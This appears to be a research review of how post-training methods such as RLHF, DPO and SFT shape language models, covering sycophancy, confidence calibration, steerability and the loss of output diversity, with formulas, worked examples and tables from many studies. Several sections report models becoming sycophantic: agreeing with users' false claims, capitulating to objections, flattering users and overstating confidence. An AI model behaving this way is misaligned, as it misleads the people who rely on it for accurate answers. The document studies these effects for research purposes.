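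A reward model's biases can come from the way developers select its data, not just from human judges. In the same study, an older reward model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Developers had selected the newer models' data to remove the bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected for it. A penalty on hedging could arise the same way, so the size of a reward model's bias doesn't measure how biased people are.

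Leng and colleagues also asked trained language models to rate their own confidence. Models that had gone through preference training chose the top of the scale far more often than the same models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. The effect on calibration was mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered without reasoning first, ordinary RLHF lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on four of six tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ECE fell from 20.8 to 17.3 points while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. If a model almost always claims high confidence, any gain in accuracy narrows the gap between the two.

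A second comparison isolates the effect of the reward model. Leng and colleagues ran RLHF twice from the same starting model and on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence rating. The first run used the ordinary reward model. The second used a version trained further to score high confidence above low confidence for better answers, and low above high for worse ones. On CommonsenseQA, the expected calibration error was 22.2 points after the first run and 12.1 after the second, with almost the same accuracy. This is strong evidence that a reward model's bias toward confidence carries over to the language model, at least when the training prompts ask for confidence ratings.

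### When optimisation amplifies agreement

The idea that judges reward agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five AI assistants and then examined human preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that people in that study were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

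In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI publicly attributed the problem to post-training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The incident fits the idea that such feedback can reward flattery. But if OpenAI's explanation is right, its choice of weighting was part of the cause, and weighting the same feedback differently might have avoided the problem.

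Neither case settles when a bias in judgements will make a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues work out the conditions mathematically. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Let a be the reference model's probability of agreeing. The change in that probability at the optimum is

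P_new(agree) − a = a · (1 − a) · ( m_agree − m_correct ) / Z,

where m_agree is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, m_correct is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the same constant as in the formula for the optimum. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct.

Suppose the reference model agrees in 20% of its answers with the false claim that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correction. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal model agrees 40% of the time, and with a beta of 0.01 it agrees more than 99.9% of the time. If the reference model were so sure of the date that it never agreed with the claim, the optimal model would never agree either, whatever the judges preferred.

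With a weak push from training (a large beta), the condition becomes simpler: agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. With a strong push, the averages may not predict the result, because the exponential gives far more weight to the highest scores. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time before training. A tenth of its agreeing answers are charming and score 1, the rest score 0, and all corrections score 0.5. Agreeing answers then average 0.1, compared with 0.5 for corrections. Training with a beta of 1 lowers the rate of agreement to about 15%, but training with a beta of 0.1 raises it to about 79%, because the model learns to give the few charming answers.

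Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward for agreement back to the judges. They assume that a single set of scores can describe the judges' choices and that the reward model learns these scores exactly. Then agreeing answers have the higher average reward if and only if the average log odds that judges prefer an agreeing answer to a correction are positive. Most judges can therefore prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons while corrections still earn the higher average reward. For example, if 55% of judges prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten but only 5% do in the tenth, the log odds are +0.2 in each of the nine and −2.9 in the tenth, which average about −0.1.

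Judges might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They suggest that developers could reduce it by having different people write the prompts and judge the answers, but they haven't tested this.

They did test how often public reward models meet the condition on average scores. To each of a set of factual questions, they added a sign that the user believed something false, then had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers call this a substantial problem, and it is one for users who ask those questions. But corrections scored higher on the other 60% to 70%, where the same theory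 predicts that moderate optimisation will make a model more candid.

Shapira and colleagues confirmed both halves of the prediction in a further experiment. They sampled several answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, which is another way of optimising for a reward model. As they sampled more answers, the rate of agreement rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and fell on the others. Across all the prompts, a version of the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the SFT version. The theory explains when optimisation increases agreement, but the effect of a whole training run depends on the mix of prompts and on how judges respond to them.

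### How often preference data rewards agreement

In large preference datasets, people favor agreement less than this view would suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three such datasets. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, crowdworkers chose between answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote between the answers of two models. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and is meant to capture a range of values.

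The researchers had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and score how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the model's decision on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority decision of human raters 92% of the time. For each dataset, the researchers computed how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives these gaps in percentage points.

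| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and the gaps were often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favored agreeable answers to users who had made an invalid moral claim. Those voters had usually written the prompt themselves, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture requires, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test that conjecture.

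Because a small beta amplifies majorities, even a slight preference in the data can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment. If 59% of judges preferred agreement on a single prompt, and the reference model favored neither answer, an optimal model with a beta of 0.1 would agree about 97% of the time. If 52.5% did, it would agree about 73% of the time. Real prompts vary, and the more agreeable answer may often have won because it was better. It is therefore less reassuring that the average preference is weak than that much of it is for agreement with valid claims.

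The researchers acknowledge that even that finding leaves a risk. A reward model trained on many examples in which the assistant rightly agrees with the user may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. The study examined judgements but didn't train models on them, so it can't show whether this happens.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and the bias can then come from the judges' instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided "contentious corrections" even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model with 20 such sets of rules, and again with 20 sets that emphasized the opposite of each value. The first group of models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average,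 compared with 36.9% for the second, and the rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the rate rose in some cases and fell in others.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to blame on judges. The study measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. About half of the DPO pairs were made without a judge, by the same method as the reasoning version's pairs, in which a large model's answer (Qwen3-32B) is preferred to a small one's (Qwen3-0.6B). Training on those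 pairs alone raised the rate to 35%.

Few examples in the preference data appeared to teach a model to give way to users. Only 4% had more than one turn, and the user made a factual correction in just 11 examples. Blank and colleagues used another language model to apply Shapira and colleagues' measure of agreement to all the pairs. About 6% of both the preferred and the rejected answers agreed with a view the user had expressed. The data appeared to favor candor, since when exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

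However, the larger Qwen model itself capitulated 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, capitulation after training fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 models with answers from different pairs of models. The ratio between the two source models' capitulation rates explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained models capitulated. DPO apparently rewards traces of a source model's habits that cannot be seen in any single answer. Removing the 60,000 answer pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce capitulation, although the method used to identify them had worked for another unwanted behavior.

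This result is consistent with the theorems of Shapira and colleagues, which concern the reward a model gets for agreeing with false claims. DPO may have created such a reward even though the data contained no example of it. The result means that sycophancy can grow even if no judge prefers agreement, and that developers can't rule it out by reading their preference data. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of multiple-choice test.

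The source of the answers also mattered for Tülu 3, an earlier open model whose developers had GPT-4-class models judge answers from a large pool of models. Its capitulation rate fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

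## The view that little of use is lost

If someone asks a base model ten times for a joke about coffee, the results may differ widely because only three are jokes. The rest might include a recipe, a list of further requests and the opening of a forum thread. An assistant that tells ten jokes, several of them alike, would look less varied on many measures but would be more useful to the person who asked.

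Researchers who think little of use is lost start from this point and add that a suitable prompt can recover many of the good answers. Both claims are mainly about diversity. They are less reassuring about candor, because a user who has a date wrong has no reason to ask the model for a correction.

### Counting only the good answers

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) points out that raw diversity is misleading when many of the outputs are of low quality. One group of researchers designed a measure called effective semantic diversity to avoid this problem. If a model answers a prompt K times and the acceptable answers contain N distinct meanings, its score is N/K.

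The researchers first applied the measure to computer programs, because a machine can check both conditions. Each of the 108 tasks specified an input, such as a whole number between 1 and 10,000, and the model had to write a function that takes this input and prints a result. The model could choose what the function did. One program might print the square of the number, and another might count how many times it can be halved before reaching 1. A program was valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if they printed the same results. The researchers drew 32 programs per task from each of 19 models in the Llama and Tülu families, which include base models and versions from several stages of post-training. They also used 100 creative-writing prompts and had a language model judge the quality of the texts and how much they differed.

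When the researchers measured differences in meaning without regard to quality, the base models were the most varied. When they counted only acceptable answers, every kind of post-training raised effective semantic diversity above that of the base models, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored well above those trained with SFT alone.

The same data also show a real loss. Suppose a base model and a preference-trained model each write 32 programs for a task. Only 8 of the base model's programs run, and all 8 do different things, so its score is 8/32, or 25%. The preference-trained model writes 24 that run. Thirteen of them compute the same function and the other 11 are all different, which makes 12 distinct functions and a score of 12/32, or 37.5%. The preference-trained model produces more distinct working programs but also repeats itself more. Two of its working programs, picked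 at random, do the same thing 28% of the time, while two of the base model's never do.

The researchers found this pattern in their real models too. Among valid programs alone, preference-trained models generally produced more duplicates than SFT models, especially after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that the larger number of good programs more than makes up for the duplicates.

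Whether a model loses useful variety depends on how many samples someone takes. Suppose one model gives a valid program 25% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 functions, and another gives a valid program 75% of the time, spread evenly over only 20. In 32 samples, the first model produces about 8 distinct valid programs on average and the second about 14. In 320 samples, the first produces about 77, and the second can't produce more than 20. A result based on 32 samples therefore applies to someone who wants a handful of good options, but it may not apply to someone who draws thousands of samples and filters them automatically.

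Assistants also have an easy advantage over base models in this comparison. A base model often fails because it doesn't do what the prompt asks, and teaching it to do so is a main purpose of SFT. Comparing SFT models with those from later stages is more informative, since they all follow instructions, but the results are less consistent. DPO raised effective semantic diversity above the SFT level in creative writing, but had no statistically significant effect on it for programs. In a smaller test with ten story prompts, the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT was no longer significant.

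### One long answer in place of several short ones

A model's answers to the same question can also become more alike because each one covers more points. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this on 434 short questions about contested topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions from online forums and similar sources, such as who the greatest woman in history is. They drew five answers to each question from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, its post-trained counterpart.

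They sorted the answers to the contested questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, and the side often changed from sample to sample. The chat model far more often presented both sides, and it did so consistently. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, the model gave up variety across samples and gained the ability to set out a range of views in one answer. (The "Overton" in the title refers to the range of views that a society considers reasonable.)

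Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. They compared each of the chat model's answers with five from the base model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer already covered. Base answers with much content that the chat answer lacked tended to be rated unhelpful. This is direct evidence that little of use was lost, but it depends heavily on GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 may have marked down some base answers that contained a good idea because they didn't sound like an assistant's.

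The table gives the results for the contested questions. Similarity is the number of distinct word stems that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The second row shows the base model given a prompt with instructions and three sample answers, which make it behave like an assistant without further training.

| | Average length in words | Similarity between samples | Helpfulness (1–5) |
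|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 37 | 0.17 | 2.21 |
| Llama 2 with sample answers | 203 | 0.23 | 4.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 412 | 0.36 | 4.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 0.45 | 4.37 |

The prompt alone accounts for about a third of the rise in similarity from the base model to the chat model. On the open-ended questions, it accounts for more than half, with similarity at 0.11 for the base model, 0.24 with the prompt and 0.34 for the chat model. Some of the narrowing therefore seems to come with answering like an assistant, whether through training or prompting.

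GPT-3.5 Turbo fits the explanation less well. Its answers were the most alike, but they averaged only 98 words, which leaves much less room for several points of view. So longer, more comprehensive answers can't be the whole reason that assistants repeat themselves.

The explanation also applies only to requests that a survey of views can satisfy. An answer that gives both sides may serve someone who asks whether a disputed claim is true, but someone who asks for a joke wants one joke, and a longer answer doesn't replace the other jokes the model might have told. Lake and colleagues studied only small models and only questions in English, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

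In a second experiment, they tried to make base models reproduce the chat models' answers without further training. Their most effective prompt contained answers to similar questions and a short summary of what the chat model had said. With this prompt, the closest of five answers from the Llama 2 base model had an average similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's answer on the open-ended questions. This was almost the same as the average similarity between two answers from the chat model, which was 0.34. On the contested questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

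Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training selects a useful part of what the base model could already produce, and adds little to it. The summaries revealed much of the answers' content, which made the task easier for the base model. The experiment also shows only that a base model can produce the assistant's answers. It doesn't test whether the assistant can still produce the base model's answers, as it must if variety survives post-training.

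### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who blame the loss of diversity on raters' preference for typical text, tested whether an assistant can do this. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several responses with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. A longer version of the prompt tells the model to sample at random from the full range of possible responses, or to give only responses with a probability below 0.10.

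Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any prompt. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but when asked for five, it gives a list of different jokes, because a list that repeated the same joke five times would be unlikely. They add that a plain list gives its items equal probability, whereas asking for probabilities leads the model to approximate the spread of answers it learned in pretraining.

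They checked this last step by asking models to name US states. When models named one state at a time, they kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large public collection of pretraining text (a KL divergence of 0.12). This is good evidence that the model still had the information, but states are a much simpler case than stories, for which nobody can list all the possible answers.

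In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 poems, stories or jokes per prompt from models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured how much the texts differed in meaning on average. One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In the three examples they print from ordinary prompting, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. The three from Verbalized Sampling are about an email from a friend who had moved to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

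Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) and agreed that the outputs were more varied. The researchers also included a prompt that asked for a list without probabilities.

| | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list achieved more than 90% of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, so asking for probabilities seems to matter more for stories.

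*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. When Llama 8B produced up to 100 answers per question, it covered 92.4% of the possibilities with a plain request for many answers and 93.8% with a version of Verbalized Sampling. GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. These results cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why the method works, but they don't weaken the case that assistants keep much of their range, because a plain request for many answers reveals that range just as well.

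The recovered variety is also useful for at least one purpose, making training data. Zhang and colleagues used different prompts to have GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 mathematics problems, then trained small models on each set. The small models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 32.8% to 30.6% after training on problems written one at a time. It rose to 34.3% with problems from plain lists and to 36.1% with problems from Verbalized Sampling. If the extra variety had consisted mostly of bad problems, the models would probably not have improved.

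Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a base model's diversity a prompt can restore by having the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 write poems after each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, or 23.8% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, the score stayed at about 30% through all the stages, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's score.

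In these results, DPO roughly halved the variety that users see by default but hardly changed how much variety a prompt could bring out, as we would expect if DPO changed only the model's default. SFT fits the view less well, because even with Verbalized Sampling the score was about a third lower after SFT than in the base model. Some of the lost variety may have come from poor poems, since the score ignores quality. The score also measures only how much the poems differ from one another, not whether the base model would have written them.

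Other evidence suggests that prompting fails to recover some good answers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores some of the base model's layers in the post-trained model. The researchers gave the restored models and ordinary post-trained ones the same Verbalized Sampling prompt on open-ended questions. In all three model families tested, the restored models gave more varied answers, nearly all of them still correct. The ordinary models must therefore have been missing correct answers that the prompt could not easily bring out.

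Even a prompt that works well helps only the people who use it. If a million people ask for a coffee joke in the ordinary way, most of them may still get the same one, about the coffee getting mugged. The loss is small for a novelist who knows to ask for ten plots and picks one, but larger for a society in which many people take the first answer they get, and for researchers who use a model's ordinary answers to represent a population's views.

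### When a prompt no longer changes the answer

The defense also assumes that a model will adopt the perspective a prompt asks for. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training can take away this ability as well. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model nearly always expresses one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any, from steerability loss, in which it becomes worse at adopting another perspective when told to. An assistant that suggests meat dishes by default but switches when the user mentions being vegan has a strong default and no loss of steerability.

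The researchers used nearly 3,000 questions about everyday decisions from a test called CDEval. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the schedule open, and the answers reflect different attitudes to uncertainty. The researchers trained twelve copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, one for each end of each dimension. They kept some questions out of the training, including all those about work and family.

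They then gave the models three tasks on the held-out questions. In the first, the model chose an answer. In the second, they instructed it to answer according to one end of the dimension, for example by putting personal autonomy first. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction in both directions. The third task tested recognition. They gave the model a description of one perspective, and it had to pick which of the two answers expressed it. Again, it had to be right for both perspectives.

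The recognition task separates two reasons why a model might not give the collectivist answer when instructed to. The model may be unable to identify that answer, or it may identify it but give the individualist answer instead of following the instruction.

The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1. The last column gives the results after a repair that the researchers tried on the narrowed models.

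| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognizes both perspectives | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions in both directions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

After SFT, the models chose the trained side almost regardless of what the prompt told them to do. The result was nearly the same for questions about work and family, although the training had included no such questions. On most questions where the models couldn't be steered, they also failed to recognize both perspectives. On a smaller number, they recognized both but still didn't follow the instructions.

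To repair the narrowed models, Dierking and colleagues trained them only on recognition questions with the correct answers. The models became steerable again after a few updates, and most of them kept the default that the earlier training had given them. This suggests that developers can give a model a firm default without making it unable to express anything else. The result doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. The researchers note that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so training on one may have carried over to the other.

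Another experiment with survey questions also suggests that recognition isn't the whole explanation. Dierking and colleagues chose political questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans, and trained copies of Llama 3.1 toward one group or the other. The models became better at recognizing which answer belonged to which group, with recognition rising from 13% to 33%, but steerability, their ability to give that answer on request, fell from 46% to 31%.

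The loss was much smaller when the models wrote answers in their own words. A language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully expresses the requested perspective. When Llama 3.1 was prompted to take the side that training had opposed, its average score fell from 6.28 before SFT to 5.12 after. At one point late in training, the models followed instructions in both directions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions, yet their written answers still leaned toward the opposing side when they were prompted to take it. The multiple-choice figures therefore greatly overstate the loss a user would notice in ordinary conversation. However, the default moved strongly toward the trained side in written answers too, from a balanced 4.00 to 6.09.

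Preference training had similar effects. In the DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the model mostly took the trained side by default at every strength of the KL penalty (beta). Steerability stayed above 80% with a beta of 2 but fell below 25% with a beta of 0.05, which is within the range developers commonly use. Training can therefore create a strong default and keep the model steerable, but with ordinary settings it may make the model less steerable.

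Disagreement in the training data only partly preserved the default. In RLHF runs on Llama 3.1 with a beta of 0.001, the models chose the favored side on 93% of questions when 75% of the training labels supported it, and on 70% when only 55% did.

These experiments show what one-sided training can do, and Dierking and colleagues say they did not design them to describe deployed models. Each copy was trained on a single kind of value question, and in most runs the same side was always right. A model can do well in this training by always choosing that side, whatever else the prompt says. Developers of real assistants train on a mix of tasks and values, often including requests to play a role, write for a particular audience or argue a given case. These examples reward a model for following the requested perspective, so they probably protect steerability. At least one of the starting models,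 GPT-4.1 mini, was already a finished assistant, so the results may apply more directly to a company that trains a finished assistant further on its own narrow data than to the original post-training.

Released models may still have lost some steerability. Dierking and colleagues cite earlier evidence that instruction-tuned models are harder to steer than their base models across many kinds of task. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one-sided judgements about values, however.

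## How much variety is lost, and at which stage

Dierking and colleagues showed that deliberately one-sided training can narrow a model severely. Researchers measure how much variety ordinary post-training removes by comparing a model's answers before and after each stage. Their results depend on what they count as a difference between two answers.

### Wording, meaning and the number of distinct answers

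The simplest measures look only at wording. Researchers count the n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of answers and divide the number of different ones by the total. Longer texts repeat more of their words, which lowers the ratio, so Karouzos and colleagues used a corrected version:

EAD = U / ( V · [ 1 − ( (V − 1) / V )^T ] ),

where T is the total number of n-grams, U is the number of different ones and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items that T random draws from the vocabulary would produce on average. Long answers therefore don't score lower merely for being long.

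A model can score well on measures of varied wording while making the same point every time. For example, the answers "Why did the coffee call the police? It got mugged" and "An espresso walked into the station this morning to report a mugging" use the same pun but have hardly any words in common, so an n-gram measure would score them as different. Their embeddings should be close together.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, pointed out that the average distance between embeddings, used in the earlier example of ten jokes, becomes less sensitive as answers become more varied. In a large sample, two equally common and unrelated jokes give an average distance of 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875, so each doubling adds less than the last.

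Their alternative estimates the effective number of distinct answers. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n answers, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If λ1, λ2 and so on are the eigenvalues of K/n, which summarize how the answers group together, then

Vendi score = exp( − Σ λi · log λi ).

When the answers fall into unrelated groups of identical jokes, the eigenvalues are each group's share of the answers. Nine identical mugging jokes and one unrelated joke have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of about 1.4, while ten unrelated jokes score 10.

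The score is harder to interpret for real answers, which are rarely identical or wholly unrelated. Two unrelated jokes told eight times each score 2.0, while sixteen answers that are all a distance of 0.155 apart score about 2.2. A score near 2 can therefore mean two different ideas or many slight variations on one.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much the answers differ logically. A second model judges whether each answer implies or contradicts another. The measure is near 0 if the answers imply one another, near 1 if they are logically independent, and above 1 if they tend to contradict one another.

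All of these measures can compare answers to one prompt or to different prompts. A model might write ten quite different stories about a lighthouse, yet open most of its stories on any subject with rain against a window. It would have high diversity within the lighthouse prompt but less diversity across prompts. Unlike the effective semantic diversity described earlier, these measures don't account for quality, so a model can raise its score by writing nonsense.

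### What the earlier comparisons found

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after SFT with models after RLHF. The RLHF models generalised better to inputs unlike their training data, but their outputs were less diverse, both among responses to the same prompt and across prompts. This was early evidence that preference training reduces variety further, though the paper left open how much SFT had already removed.

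Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages of training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reported that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the spread of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs. By the time Karouzos and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026, researchers had attributed losses in storytelling to DPO, losses in creative tasks to the reward stage and losses in reasoning to SFT. These studies used different models, data and tasks, so their findings could all be correct.

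Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared models with people. They wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for a population of human subjects, whose ideas differ from person to person. In one test, people had chosen the color they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and had later chosen again. If everyone shared the same vague idea of the color of obligation, one person's two choices would differ about as much as the choices of two different people. The researchers therefore scored each word by

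| internal difference − population difference | / √2,

averaged over people. If one person's choices differ by 20 units and different people's choices differ by 42, the score is about 15.6. The human average was 15.8.

The researchers simulated 150 people with each of ten open models and asked each simulated person for two colors per word. To make the simulated people differ, they raised the temperature or put text before the question, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job. The models formed five pairs, each with one version that had gone through preference training and one that had not. In most pairs, the version without preference training had gone through SFT, so the comparison came close to isolating the effect of preference training.

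No model came close to the human average score of 15.8. Preference training lowered scores by about 0.5 points on average, which was statistically significant but small relative to the human average. Most of the shortfall was therefore already present in models without preference training.

A second test used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues estimated from the answers the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability averaged 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference training lowered the models' probabilities by about 8 percentage points, and only a few models without it reached the human level. One pair of models, based on Google's Gemma, did not follow the pattern.

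The test also shows that a diversity score can mislead. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased the models' diversity more than describing a person did. Scrambled text gives a model no basis for expressing a different view, so the higher score probably reflected noise rather than humanlike differences between individuals. All ten models had 7 billion parameters, and several gave so many invalid answers that the researchers excluded those models from parts of the analysis.

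### Three routes from the same base model

Karouzos and colleagues tracked how much variety Olmo 3 lost at each stage of training. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summarizing, coding, mathematics, storytelling and questions about contested values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and they drew 16 answers to each prompt. They removed any written reasoning before measuring variety, so their figures describe only the final answers.

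The versions belong to three lineages. Think, the reasoning version, learned in SFT from worked solutions by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct, the chat version, went through the same kinds of training, but its SFT examples came from more sources and contained no written reasoning. The six RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

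The table shows how much the average distance between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. Sampling settings explain little of this drop. Every model used the same settings, and the base model's answers would have been slightly more varied at its recommended settings.

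Stories lost much of their variety in meaning but gained variety in wording. For Think, the average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. EAD is also low when a base model repeats itself within one story, so part of the rise may have come from fixing that fault. Another language model chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

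Diversity also fell sharply on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, where Think and Instruct each kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. On the logical measure, however, Think still scored 1.04, compared with 1.09 for the base model and 0.95 for Instruct. Think's answers may have continued to take opposing positions in increasingly similar language, or they may have been incoherent. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which.

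### Why the stage alone doesn't explain the loss

Instruct's developers began its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from the Think model, which had already finished its own SFT and had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. The second round of SFT raised this to 62%. The table makes Instruct appear to have lost 38% of its diversity in one step from the base model, but that figure is the net result of both rounds. SFT can therefore reduce a model's diversity, but can also increase it in a model that has already been narrowed.

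Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the data explains the difference. Two related teachers solve problems in similar ways, and a model trained to imitate them learns that narrow range. This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The SFT data for Think and Instruct also differed in the tasks they covered and in whether they included written reasoning, and the two models' DPO data differed too. Only Instruct started from a model that had already been through SFT.

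A more controlled experiment supports the idea that SFT data matters. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares models trained on either diverse or similar worked solutions and then given the same reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 32 answers to each of 3,822 questions and compared pairs of adjacent words in the openings of correct answers. The models trained on diverse solutions varied their wording more. This shows that an effect of the SFT data can survive later training, though, as the researchers note, it doesn't prove that the models reasoned in more ways.

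The amount of SFT also matters. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares versions of a model saved after different amounts of SFT. On mathematics problems, a moderately trained version was right on the first try 15.2% of the time, and a version trained much further was right 15.8% of the time. But when given several tries, the moderately trained version solved 30.5% of the problems at least once, and the other solved only 27.0%. The extra SFT had slightly improved the typical answer but removed some of the correct alternatives.

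The effect of DPO depended on how much variety remained. It removed little from Think, which had already narrowed, and much more from Instruct. Its effect on Instruct also varied by task. DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, DPO increased diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

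The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all their diversity partly because they had changed little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Where reinforcement learning improved the answers, the loss of diversity was sometimes large. The version trained on general chat beat the base model in 77% of comparisons on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, but its average distance between answers fell from 0.319 to 0.155, close to Think's 0.146. The 93% average for retained diversity therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning could turn a base model into a good assistant without narrowing it.

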